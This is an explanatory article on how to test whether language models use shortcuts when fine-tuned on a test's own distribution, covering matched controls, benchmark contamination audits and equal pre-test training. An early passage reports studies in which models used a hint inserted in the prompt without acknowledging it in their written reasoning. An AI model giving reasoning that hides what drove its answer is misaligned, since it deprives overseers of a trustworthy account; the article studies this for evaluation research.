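# Testing whether language models rely on shortcuts when they were trained on the test distribution

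## How a shortcut test works and how training on its questions confuses the result

Large language models often write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres will typically use Pythagoras's theorem to find that the third side is 13, add the three sides, and answer 30. Chains like this often improve the answers. They also look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people who check models for errors or safety would like to trust that record.

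A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a triangle problem as an example. If someone inserts a false sum of 32 into the prompt, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. The paper also reviews experiments in which researchers put a ready-made answer in the prompt. Two models from early 2025 acknowledged it only some of the time: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Failure to mention a hint is indirect evidence, though, and the paper relays a warning that such counts can overstate the problem. In a shortcut test, the experimenter instead changes which ways of reaching the answer the prompt leaves available, then checks whether the model still reaches it.

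A shortcut test is easy to misread when the model has already trained on the same kind of question, with the same hints and layout. The model may just do what it learned to do on such prompts. The result would then reflect that training and might have little to do with how the model reasons elsewhere.

### Shortcuts in the prompt and in the weights

A shortcut is any route to the answer that skips the steps the tester wants to measure. Shortcuts can be in the prompt, like the false sum above (in-context shortcuts), or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (learned shortcuts). A model asked for the capital of the country that houses the Louvre can answer "Paris" without first identifying France, if its training text mentioned the Louvre and Paris together often enough. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps,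 describes this pattern as a direct link between the first and last item that bypasses the one in between. In one study it covers, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such links.

The simplest shortcut a model can learn is to memorise the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested models without letting them write out any reasoning. Models that had trained on the test questions could still answer reworded versions, because the memorised link between question and answer survives rewording, but their scores fell steeply when the numbers in the questions changed.

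A shortcut can be valid, meaning it gives the correct answer on the item at hand, or misleading, like the false sum. The number tricks in *SenseMath* (2026) are valid, but models mostly didn't use them until prompted to. Testers call any feature they add to a prompt a "cue" if it points to an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" differently, to mean a correlation in the training data that may not hold later, so unreliability is part of the meaning. A valid shortcut in a prompt can be reliable, and is just a different way to reach the answer from the one being tested. Valid shortcuts are hard to detect because a model that follows one gives the same answer as a model that used the tested method, whereas following a misleading cue gives a wrong answer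 and lowers accuracy.

### An invented puzzle

The following puzzle and all its success rates are invented. A prompt contains four rules: a leads to b, b leads to c, c leads to d, and a leads directly to d. The task is to name the letter at the end of the trail from a. The answer is d, and a model can reach it in three steps or in one, so accuracy doesn't show which route it took. The written chain may not help much either, since a model could get d from the direct rule and then write out the three links as if it had followed them.

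Now delete "b leads to c" and leave everything else in place. The direct rule still gives d, so a model that uses it still answers correctly. A model that only follows the links gets as far as b and fails. The success rate on these broken prompts therefore separates two kinds of behaviour that the intact prompt cannot tell apart. (Some researchers edit the model's own written chain instead of the prompt, which is a different test.)

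Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran deletions of this sort on real benchmarks. One was MuSiQue, a set of questions that call for facts from several passages. Three recent models averaged 87.4% with the full text. When the experimenters removed the evidence for one link, the average fell to 65.4%. When they instead removed a similar length of background text, it stayed at 87.3%, so the loss of the evidence did the damage and the mere act of cutting did not. The more telling figure is their Behavioral Necessity Rate. Among questions a model first answered correctly, it is the average share of links whose removal makes the answer fail:

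BNR = E[1 − D | F = 1]

Here F is 1 if the model answers correctly on the full text, and D is 1 if it answers correctly after the deletion. On MuSiQue the rate was 27.4%, so models that were correct on the full text were still correct after nearly three out of four deletions, even though each deletion removed a fact that the benchmark's makers thought necessary.

Tao and colleagues could not tell from that number which route the models took instead. A model may remember the answer, find a shorter path in the remaining text, or exploit some surface pattern. When the researchers rebuilt the questions with fictional names and added complete rival paths to wrong answers, the rate rose to 94.4%. The invented puzzle has the same advantage, because its arbitrary letters leave nothing to remember and the experimenter knows about the one direct rule, having added it deliberately.

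A test can also remove the shortcut itself. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) measures reliance as the relative drop in accuracy on data where the shortcut does not apply, such as when the correct answer no longer shares words with the question.

A model can succeed on a broken prompt even if it doesn't use the shortcut on intact ones. It might guess d, a prominent letter in the puzzle, without using any rule. A more serious problem is that it may follow the links on intact prompts and use the direct rule only when it finds a gap. A high success rate therefore shows that the model will use the direct rule when it has to, not that it normally does. A low success rate is better evidence that the model doesn't use the shortcut, because the model failed even though the prompt contained a rule sufficient to reach the answer. This holds only if the model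 is able to use such a rule.

### Checking that each route is open

For that reason a shortcut test needs items that offer one route at a time. In the puzzle, the full set would look like this:

| Prompt | Rules stated | What the answer d indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | a→b, b→c, c→d, a→d | Nothing about the route |
| Broken chain | a→b, c→d, a→d | The model took the direct rule, or guessed |
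| Chain-only | a→b, b→c, c→d | The model can follow the links |
| Shortcut-only | a→d, plus unrelated rules | The model can apply a direct rule |
| No route | a→b, c→d | The model guesses |

If a model rarely gives d on broken prompts but does well on shortcut-only items, it can use a direct rule but passes over it when a chain is present. If it also fails the shortcut-only items, it may have lost the ability to use direct rules, or it may be thrown by any prompt that doesn't look like its training data. Neither explanation amounts to a preference for the chain. Similarly, a model that nearly always succeeds on broken prompts may be taking the shortcut because it can't use the chain, unless it also does well on chain-only items.

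Kim, Lee and colleagues found a version of this mistake in research on image models (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026). A popular benchmark shows pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, then scores a model by the share of its correct responses that match the shape. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, even though the first model recognises very little. The score can also rise simply because the model got worse at recognising texture. Fine-tuning might produce the same kind of change in a language model's use of direct rules.

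### Three kinds of exposure

Every test draws its items from an evaluation distribution, which is the kind of questions, cues and formats its makers chose. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can expose the model to that distribution in three ways.

The model's training data may have included the test items themselves. In the puzzle, the same four rules with the same letters would have appeared in training, along with the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this direct contamination. The remedy is to keep the test items out of the training data.

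The model may have been trained on the same type of task, say thousands of other letter puzzles, without seeing any of the test items. This matters because a model that has seen three school mathematics questions may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand may answer the next from habit (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Reasoning*). *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the effect of such training extends. Olmo 3, a model with public training data, was fine-tuned on half the items of a reasoning benchmark named MuSR. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, nearly the same as the 87.9% on the items used for fine-tuning. Memorised answers can't easily explain that gain. Accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed at about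 28%, but that is close to chance, so it is only weak evidence that nothing transferred.

Finally, the training data may have included the test's cues and format, such as prompts that place a direct rule beside a chain, hints with a particular wording, or answers in a particular place. A model can be trained on many letter chains without ever seeing one with a direct rule beside it. This exposure matters most for a shortcut test because the test measures how the model responds to the cue.

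Writing new test items solves neither of the last two problems, because the new items still follow the old template. Angulo and colleagues classify both problems as distributional contamination. They note that, unlike other kinds of training leak, this kind changes what a score measures without inflating it, so it can't be detected by looking for an inflated score. Setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, as is usual, fails for the same reason. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) explains that, for fake-news detectors that had learned to rely on text length, the shortcut is equally present in the training and test portions.

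### Splitting the fall between two causes

Three versions of one model perform differently on the puzzle's broken prompts. The first, which was not fine-tuned on puzzles like these, succeeds on 70% of them. The second was trained on chains without direct rules and succeeds on 65%. The third was trained on prompts that included the direct rule, with sample answers that always went through every link, and succeeds on 10%.

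Someone who tested only the final version would conclude that the model ignores a valid shortcut and follows its chain. The model did not behave this way before training. The untrained version is the matched zero-shot control, which uses the same starting model, items, prompts and scoring, but no training on the evaluation distribution. The success rate falls by 60 points from the untrained version to the final one.

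Fine-tuning of any sort can shift a model's behaviour, however, so not all of the 60 points need have to do with shortcuts. The version that trained on chains alone is there to measure this. It is a trained control, a model with the same amount and format of training but without the shortcut, or without the shortcut's link to the answer. The fall then splits in two:

70 − 10 = (70 − 65) + (65 − 10) = 5 + 55

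Five points come from general fine-tuning on chains, and 55 come from seeing the direct rules in training. With 200 broken prompts per model, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 65% is about 4.7 points, so the true effect of general fine-tuning could well be zero. The 55-point effect is too large to be explained by sampling error.

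The split also depends on how well the trained control matches. If its prompts simply lack the direct rule, they are one sentence shorter, and the experimenter would do better to fill the gap with an irrelevant rule such as "e leads to f". Cutting the shortcut's link to the answer is the other option, and Matton and colleagues show exactly what it achieves in a simpler setting. Their models guess a label, such as an occupation, from a text that also carries a shortcut, such as the gender of the person described. Under their assumptions the trained model's log-odds for the label are the sum of two terms: one from the relevant content, and one from the shortcut value s alone,

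λ(s) = log [ P(s | label present) / P(s | label absent) ]

with both probabilities taken from the training data. If a pronoun is four times as common in biographies with the label as in those without, it multiplies the odds by four. If it is equally common in both, λ is zero and the pronoun has no pull. Training on data balanced in this way is their gold standard for a model free of the shortcut.

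In the puzzle, balancing would be a mistake, and leaving the direct rule out of training is cleaner. Balancing would mean training on direct rules that often point to the wrong letter, so the model could learn not to follow direct rules. Its success on broken prompts would then drop too, and the control would hide the effect it was meant to isolate.

An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues shows why the middle version is worth training. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten MuSR questions. On MuSR items that neither set covered, the clean copy scored 7.8 points above the starting model, and the other copy scored 9.9 points above the clean one. Without the clean copy, the whole 17.7-point gain would have seemed to come from the rewritten questions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise compares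 models trained with and without planted shortcuts. Researchers who cannot run both trainings sometimes compare the changes in an exposed group and an unexposed group, a method called difference-in-differences.

### What the trained model has learned

The 10% figure still shows that the last version ignores the direct rule on these prompts, and the model would keep ignoring it on new puzzles with new letters. But the figure can't show why. The model may have learned to work through every step whatever other rules are available, or it may have learned only to skip the rule that jumps ahead in letter puzzles with this layout. Both would produce the same behaviour on every training item and every test item from the same distribution.

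*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses training examples where a shortcut and the proper computation give the same answer, and test examples where their answers differ. Accuracy on the training distribution shows only that the model could learn the task, so the test examples are needed to show which rule it learned. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two sets, even when a model is trained on step-by-step solutions. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), a small model trained on written proofs solved familiar problems well but did poorly on unfamiliar ones, and it relied on shortcuts in the local structure of the problems' graphs.

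Supporting the broader claim about the puzzle model would require testing it on shortcuts that look different, such as a user's remark that gives away the answer or a formula that replaces a long sum. The 55 points are a reason to doubt that the model would ignore those too, but they don't prove that it would use them.

Treating 10% as the good result is also odd, because the direct rule is valid and appears in the prompt, and a sensible person given a broken chain would use it. A model that fails here is worse at the puzzle, although it is easier to interpret because its answers depend on the steps it writes down.

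### What the untrained control has to match

"Zero-shot" usually describes a prompt, but here it describes a model's training. *The Prompt Report* (2024) defines a zero-shot prompt as one that describes the task and includes no worked examples. A zero-shot control is a model that has not been trained on the task. Its prompt may include worked examples, provided that the trained model sees the same ones, while a heavily fine-tuned model given a prompt without examples is zero-shot only in the prompting sense. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses the term for the absence of both worked examples and task training, and notes that it has become ambiguous for language models because their enormous training texts already cover so many tasks. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) also acknowledges that a model's original training may still have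 included something like the task, even without fine-tuning on it. The control therefore removes one known source of exposure but does not guarantee that the model has had no other.

Everything else should be the same for both models. The comparison has to begin from the same weights, since two releases of one model family may differ in far more than the training in question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, lists settings that move a score while the model stays as it was:

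- the length limit on the output, which can cut a chain off before its answer
- whether the model's thinking mode is on
- whether the model picks its most likely words or samples at random, and at what temperature
- whether it gets one try or several
- how strictly the scoring program looks for the answer

The guide's rule is to run both models through the same evaluation. According to the guide, most self-deception comes from measuring your own model carefully and then comparing the result with a number from someone else's paper.

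The scoring program needs particular scrutiny because training often changes where a model puts its answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 500 science questions, a program that checked only inside a marked answer box found a gain of 30.6 points. A program that also checked the running text found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs. The box-only program had missed the base model's answers when they were written as "The correct answer is B". Using identical user prompts may not prevent this problem, because the default system message for some of Lyu's models, which users never see, already included an instruction to use the box.

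In the puzzle, a mismatch like that could make the fall in accuracy look smaller or larger than it is. If the program missed three in seven of the untrained model's correct answers, it would score that model at 40% instead of 70%, and the 60-point fall would shrink to 30 points. If the program instead missed correct answers from the model that trained with direct rules, part of the fall would come from punctuation but would look like strict adherence to the chain.

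Models given the same prompt may not be equally able to use it. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on structural mechanics, some models had to rank parts of a structure although their training had never required ranking, and two sets of results fell below the untrained model's. *OraclePhys* then gave every model the same two worked examples. The untrained model's score barely changed, which suggests that the examples revealed little about the task. Both anomalies disappeared, which showed that those trained models had been failing at the format.

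Two examples can teach a model the format, but they may not make up for thousands of rounds of practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that testing base models directly can badly underrate them because the task is new to them, and that much of the apparent lead of fine-tuned models disappeared once every model had practised. An untrained model that does poorly on letter puzzles may be unable to solve them or may just be unfamiliar with them, and even a control that perfectly matches the items, prompts and scoring doesn't show which.

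## Training on the test task: making exposure equal across models

A model that does badly on an unfamiliar test may need only a little training on that kind of task. If some models have had that training and others haven't, one remedy is to train them all on the same material before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed this for ordinary benchmark scores in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The paper argues that unequal exposure can distort comparisons in general, though it isn't about shortcuts.

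Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks while training a model, even if the model never sees a question from the test. Some developers add instructions and answers to the text a model first learns from. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of that text to resemble question answering, and the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of text by testing candidates on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It can also be very effective. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web documents that resembled the training examples of ten benchmarks and removed overlaps with the test questions. This matched the accuracy of a strong rival selection method with less than half the computing power.

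### Fifty-six models before and after the same training

The study tested 56 base models, which have been trained on text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers split the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention the practices above around then.

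Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so a comparison of plain averages would be unfair. The researchers instead fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in its initial training, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays at r up to the threshold c_e, then rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power.

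They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report these gaps, in percentage points and ignoring their sign:

| Models compared | Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after shared fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
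| Newer and older | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older, with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older, with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as expected if the newer ones had already been trained on the test task. After fine-tuning, accuracy still rose with computing power, and the equation fitted the scores better than before, so fine-tuning did not close the gap by making all models score the same.

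The lower half of the table comes from an experiment in which the researchers created the confound themselves. They took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on task data. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. Further training of both groups then erased the lead. The method assumes that the benefit of task training levels off, so that after enough of it a head start no longer affects scores. That assumption held in this experiment, where the researchers knew exactly which models had the head start.

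The remaining gaps are not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are zero. A related regression in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimates the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a true advantage of five or six points is still compatible with the data. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, with a standard error of 0.9.

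The shared fine-tuning also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose developers openly included instruction data, beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computing power, and all the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterward, the three families followed nearly the same curve of score against computing power. Across all 56 models, the GSM8K ranking shifted by an average of 7.7 places per model, and one model moved 21 places.

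### Format skill behind the gap

Most of the MMLU gap had little to do with knowledge. MMLU lists four answers and asks for a letter. Testers usually run the benchmarks ARC Challenge and HellaSwag without showing the options together, and take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In that format the newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, the newer models had an advantage about as large as their advantage on MMLU, and fine-tuning every model on multiple-choice questions removed it. Running MMLU without the lettered options also removed the newer models' advantage on that benchmark. Memorised answers can't easily explain this pattern, since the questions and answers were the same in both formats.

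Shared training seems to work less well when its format differs slightly from the test's. On MMLU Pro, fine-tuning shrank the gap by only 19%. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, but most of the training questions had four, so the models had hardly practised giving an answer such as "G". When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap left after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This fits the explanation, but a change of 0.8 points is weak evidence, and newer models may also be genuinely better at these harder questions. On the most difficult part of the MATH benchmark, the gap shrank by a third and stayed significant. It almost disappeared on MuSR and GPQA, two other benchmarks from the same leaderboard.

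### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Small models score near chance, but accuracy climbs steeply above some amount of computing power. Researchers call these abilities emergent, and they are hard to predict from smaller models.

In the equation, c_e is the amount of compute at which emergence begins. For older models on MMLU, it was about 10²² arithmetic operations of initial training, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then measured the threshold repeatedly while fine-tuning these models on multiple-choice questions. After 64,000 examples, it had dropped to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many and the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Progress above and below the threshold also became more regular, with a straight line relating accuracy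 to log C explaining 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after. The pattern was the same on GSM8K.

An earlier explanation was that emergence is an artifact of the metric. Accuracy counts a nearly correct answer as wrong, so steady progress can look like a jump. But on MMLU, the jump remained when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which uses the probability a model assigns to each option. The curve became smoother when they removed the lettered options, so much of the apparent jump in knowledge was probably a jump in the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. After training on 64,000 examples, there was still a threshold, but at a much smaller model size.

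In a shortcut test, small models could likewise seem unable to use a direct rule when they are only unfamiliar with the format.

### Practice without an answer key

Equal fine-tuning requires suitable training questions, and many benchmarks don't come with any. The choice of questions also affects scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

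Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, lets a model practise on the test questions themselves and uses almost no labels. It has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts a single question whose answer the researchers know. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely, which teaches the model what a proper answer looks like.
2. The model then attempts the test questions, without their answers, 32 times each. The most common answer to each question counts as correct, and the attempts that agree with it earn the reward.

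The single labelled example can be essential. When Wang and Heckel trained a small model without it on a benchmark of clinical diagnoses, the model ended up answering appendicitis 99.93% of the time. A unanimous vote earns the full reward even when it is wrong, so training did not correct the error.

Practising on the test questions might inflate the scores. To check, the researchers trained models on 250 questions from MATH500 and tested them on the other 250. The models did almost equally well on both halves, so they had not just settled on answers to particular questions. But the check can't detect a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark, because any habit a model picked up from one half would help it equally on the other.

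Other groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, for reasoning. Their versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average, but this lead shrank to almost nothing once every model had been trained on the test task. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

That conclusion may be somewhat too strong, because the earlier scores came from other groups' papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's own runs. Differences in prompts and scoring could account for part of the 27 points. In a smaller experiment with a Llama model, the base model's score on MATH500 rose from a published 0.6% to 40.5%, while its fine-tuned variant's fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra training shouldn't make a model worse, so the two sets of scores probably aren't strictly comparable. Still, the final scores all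 come from one set-up, where the gap was under six points.

Equal practice doesn't erase every difference between models. One variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, was an exception and kept a consistent lead after the procedure. It had been trained on the output of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can improve reasoning in ways that remain when models are equally familiar with the task.

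### What unlabelled test text does to a score

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, examined more closely whether seeing test questions without their answers inflates a score. The experiments used 25 text-classification tasks and two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. For each task Dubey compared three versions of a model:

- one with no extra training on text from the task
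- one with extra training on unlabelled texts drawn separately from the test
- one with extra training on the unlabelled texts of the test itself

Every version then learned the classification task from the same 50 or 100 labelled examples. Extra training on separate texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Replacing those texts with the test's own changed average accuracy by −0.4 to +0.5 points, with no consistent direction. Dubey also gave a larger model, Mistral 7B, extra training on complete prompts that included the possible answers, and again found no inflation in accuracy.

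The null result is credible because Dubey repeated each comparison 20 to 100 times per task, drawing new data each time. With a single draw per task, one configuration would have had a 47% chance of showing a significant bias in one direction or the other.

However, the result covers only models that saw the text of the test items, without labels, in an additional round of training after their initial one. Dubey did not test labelled items, texts mixed into the initial training, or methods that train on guessed labels. Wang and Heckel's majority vote produces guessed labels, so their procedure has to rely on its own split-half check.

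Dubey's comparison also holds exposure to the type of task constant, because both versions had trained on text from the same source and only the particular items differed. The null result is therefore no evidence against the worry that a model learns the cues and format of a test. If anything, the gain of 2.2 to 6.3 points from separate texts shows how much a model can benefit from material of the right type without seeing any test items. Dubey points out that this gain could be misleading if the model improves only on the benchmark.

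### Training everyone or leaving a model untrained

Equal training and an untrained control measure different things. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, describe equal training as a measure of a model's potential rather than its out-of-the-box performance. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time on average, and afterwards about 88% (average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). That consistency is valuable to someone choosing a model to adapt to a new job. But a shortcut test is usually about a model's default behavior, which equal training overwrites.

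In the letter puzzle, the untrained version succeeded on 70% of the broken prompts, and the version trained on prompts with a direct rule succeeded on 10%. If the experimenter gave the untrained version the same training, its success rate would presumably fall to about 10% as well. As in the MMLU case, this would show that exposure explained the difference. But if the experimenter had trained every model before testing any, they would never have seen the 70% result. Ten models from ten companies might all ignore the direct rule after such training, and readers could easily mistake this for a general fact about language models.

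Equal training can also teach every model to use a shortcut that none used before. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, fine-tuned a video model on questions built from a benchmark's own templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was shown the video and by 18.8 points when it wasn't. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, found that all seven video models they fine-tuned became much better at answering from the text alone, even though the researchers had first removed questions the base model could reliably answer that way. Comparing those seven models after fine-tuning would have been fair in that all had the same preparation, but all would have learned the shortcut.

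Practice by majority vote has another problem in a shortcut test. On the puzzle's intact prompts, the direct rule and the chain both lead to d, so the vote rewards either route. On broken prompts, it would amplify whatever a model already tends to do. If a model answers d in 70% of its attempts at a prompt, d wins the vote and training pushes that share towards 100%. If another model answers d in 10% of its attempts and mostly stops at b, b wins and training pushes the share of d answers towards zero. The practice is meant to remove differences between models, but it would widen the gap between these two.

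An untrained control avoids these problems, but it may do poorly because the format is unfamiliar. Before practice, all the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, and Wang and Heckel found that a small Gemma model scored 21.9% on the clinical benchmark, which is below chance, and 42.3% after practice. This kind of failure is especially misleading on broken prompts, because a model that can't handle the format looks just like one that ignores the direct rule. The drop from the untrained to the trained version is then too small, and the experimenter underestimates the effect of training. The shortcut-only prompts can reveal this problem.

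An untrained control may also have been exposed to the test data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that their prompts did not contain.

A sensible compromise is to let every model practise the format without the shortcut. In the puzzle, this means training on chains alone, as in the trained control, or on unrelated questions that require the same style of answer. There is some evidence that this can work, since practice on other multiple-choice questions removed the newer models' advantage on HellaSwag. But practice on four-option questions left most of the gap on MMLU Pro's ten-option questions. The practice material has to be close enough to the test to teach the format, but the closer it is, the more likely it is to teach the shortcut too. The experimenter should therefore also test a copy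 with no practice. If the practised and unpractised copies treat the direct rule alike, the practice probably did no harm. If they differ, testing the unpractised copy on the shortcut-only prompts can help show whether it was struggling with the format.

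## Contamination audits: telling seen questions from the general effects of fine-tuning

Comparing a model trained on the test distribution with one that wasn't shows the overall effect of that training, but not whether the model got better at the task or just memorized answers to particular questions. Contamination audits try to distinguish the two. They test for learned shortcuts from a question straight to its answer, rather than for reliance on hints in a prompt, but they require many of the same controls as a shortcut test.

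### Leaked questions in old and new wording

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) contaminated models on purpose, so they knew which questions each model had seen. They took 200 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and used three wordings of each. The public form is the published question, and the two fresh forms change the names, objects and sentence structure but keep the numbers and the answer. They added the public forms of 100 randomly chosen questions to a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples. They kept the other 100 questions and all the fresh forms out of training.

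The first model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | Wording | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | Public | 0.460 | 0.610 | +0.150 |
| Leaked | Fresh | 0.485 | 0.570 | +0.085 |
| Not leaked | Public | 0.490 | 0.400 | −0.090 |
| Not leaked | Fresh | 0.515 | 0.425 | −0.090 |

On the leaked questions, scores rose 15 points with the trained wording and 8.5 points with the fresh wording. A model with real skill should do equally well on both. The 6.5-point difference therefore measures only the part of the leak's effect that depends on the exact wording.

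The questions that did not leak show how much this leaves out. Accuracy on them fell by nine points in both wordings, because the fine-tuning damaged the model's arithmetic in general. Without the leak, the other 100 questions would presumably have fallen by about as much. A difference-in-differences estimate allows for this:

effect of the leak = change on leaked questions − change on unleaked questions

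For the public wording this gives 0.150 − (−0.090) = 0.240, and for the fresh wording 0.085 − (−0.090) = 0.175. The leak added 24 points on the wording the model trained on and 17.5 points on wordings it had never seen. Nearly three quarters of the benefit remained after rewording, although the 95% interval for that share is very wide, from 19% to 168%.

The method comes from econometrics. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used it to estimate how much training on a piece of text improves a model's prediction of that text. It takes little compute because it doesn't require training a second model without the text, but it assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the exposure. Random assignment makes this assumption plausible for the GSM8K questions.

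Opoku and Banahene repeated the experiment on four small models, with four training runs each. The leak's estimated effect averaged 25.2 points on the public wording and 19.2 on the fresh wording, but it varied a lot between models. For StableLM-2-1.6B it was slightly larger on the fresh wording, so an audit that only compared the two wordings would have missed an 18-point effect. In one run, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the unleaked questions, and much of its estimated 50-point effect came from accuracy on the leaked questions not falling in the same way. The estimate compares the change in accuracy on leaked questions with the change on unleaked ones, so a positive estimate doesn't always mean that accuracy rose.

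### When the unleaked questions change too

Difference-in-differences also assumes that leaking some questions doesn't help the model answer the rest. If it does, scores on the unleaked questions rise too, and the subtraction removes part of the effect.

In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene compared models trained on leaked questions with models trained on unrelated arithmetic practice. For SmolLM2-360M, the leak raised the advantage of public over fresh wording by 2.0 points. Within the contaminated models, however, this advantage had spread across the whole set and was no larger for leaked questions than for unleaked ones. The effect on accuracy can be much larger. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on half of MuSR also raised scores on the other half. Even at realistic rates of contamination, they found gains of 10 to 11 points on unseen questions.

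*Hubble* (2025) trained models with and without inserted test questions and found a contrasting result. It inserted one question from each of many WinoGrande pairs, which are nearly identical questions with opposite answers. The models did not do better on the other question in each pair. This is an unusual case, though, because the remembered answer is wrong for the other question, which could cancel out any general benefit.

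A safer comparison adds a second model that has the same training without the leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, did this with five pairs of training runs on a small Pythia model. They exposed one model in each pair to material from 200 reading-comprehension questions, held back another 200, and measured how well both models predicted the text of each group. When the exposed models had trained only on the answers, their results for the two groups differed by 0.19 standard deviations. The clean models showed a similar difference, and subtracting it left −0.01. Without the clean models, the 0.19 could have been mistaken for a weak trace of exposure. Exposure to the full questions and answers left an effect of 1.01 standard deviations, and paraphrases left 0.70.

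The clean copy is a trained control, like the version of the puzzle model trained only on chains. One pair of copies may not be enough to measure a small effect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), which uses Hubble's clean models as its baseline, notes that paired models sometimes disagree even on questions neither has seen.

### A failed leak and a misleading selection

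Opoku and Banahene also tried to contaminate StableLM-2-1.6B with questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 46% to 28%, while accuracy on the others rose from 40% to 44%, so the estimated effect of the leak was −22 points. They had decided in advance to treat any effect below +5 points as a failed leak, so they drew no conclusion about whether contamination carries over to reworded questions.

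The cause was a mismatch between training and scoring. The leaked examples ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A", but the scoring program ignored letters and chose the option whose text the model gave the highest probability. The model had learned to favour the option listed first, and chose it for 68% of the leaked questions. The training had looked successful because the loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16.

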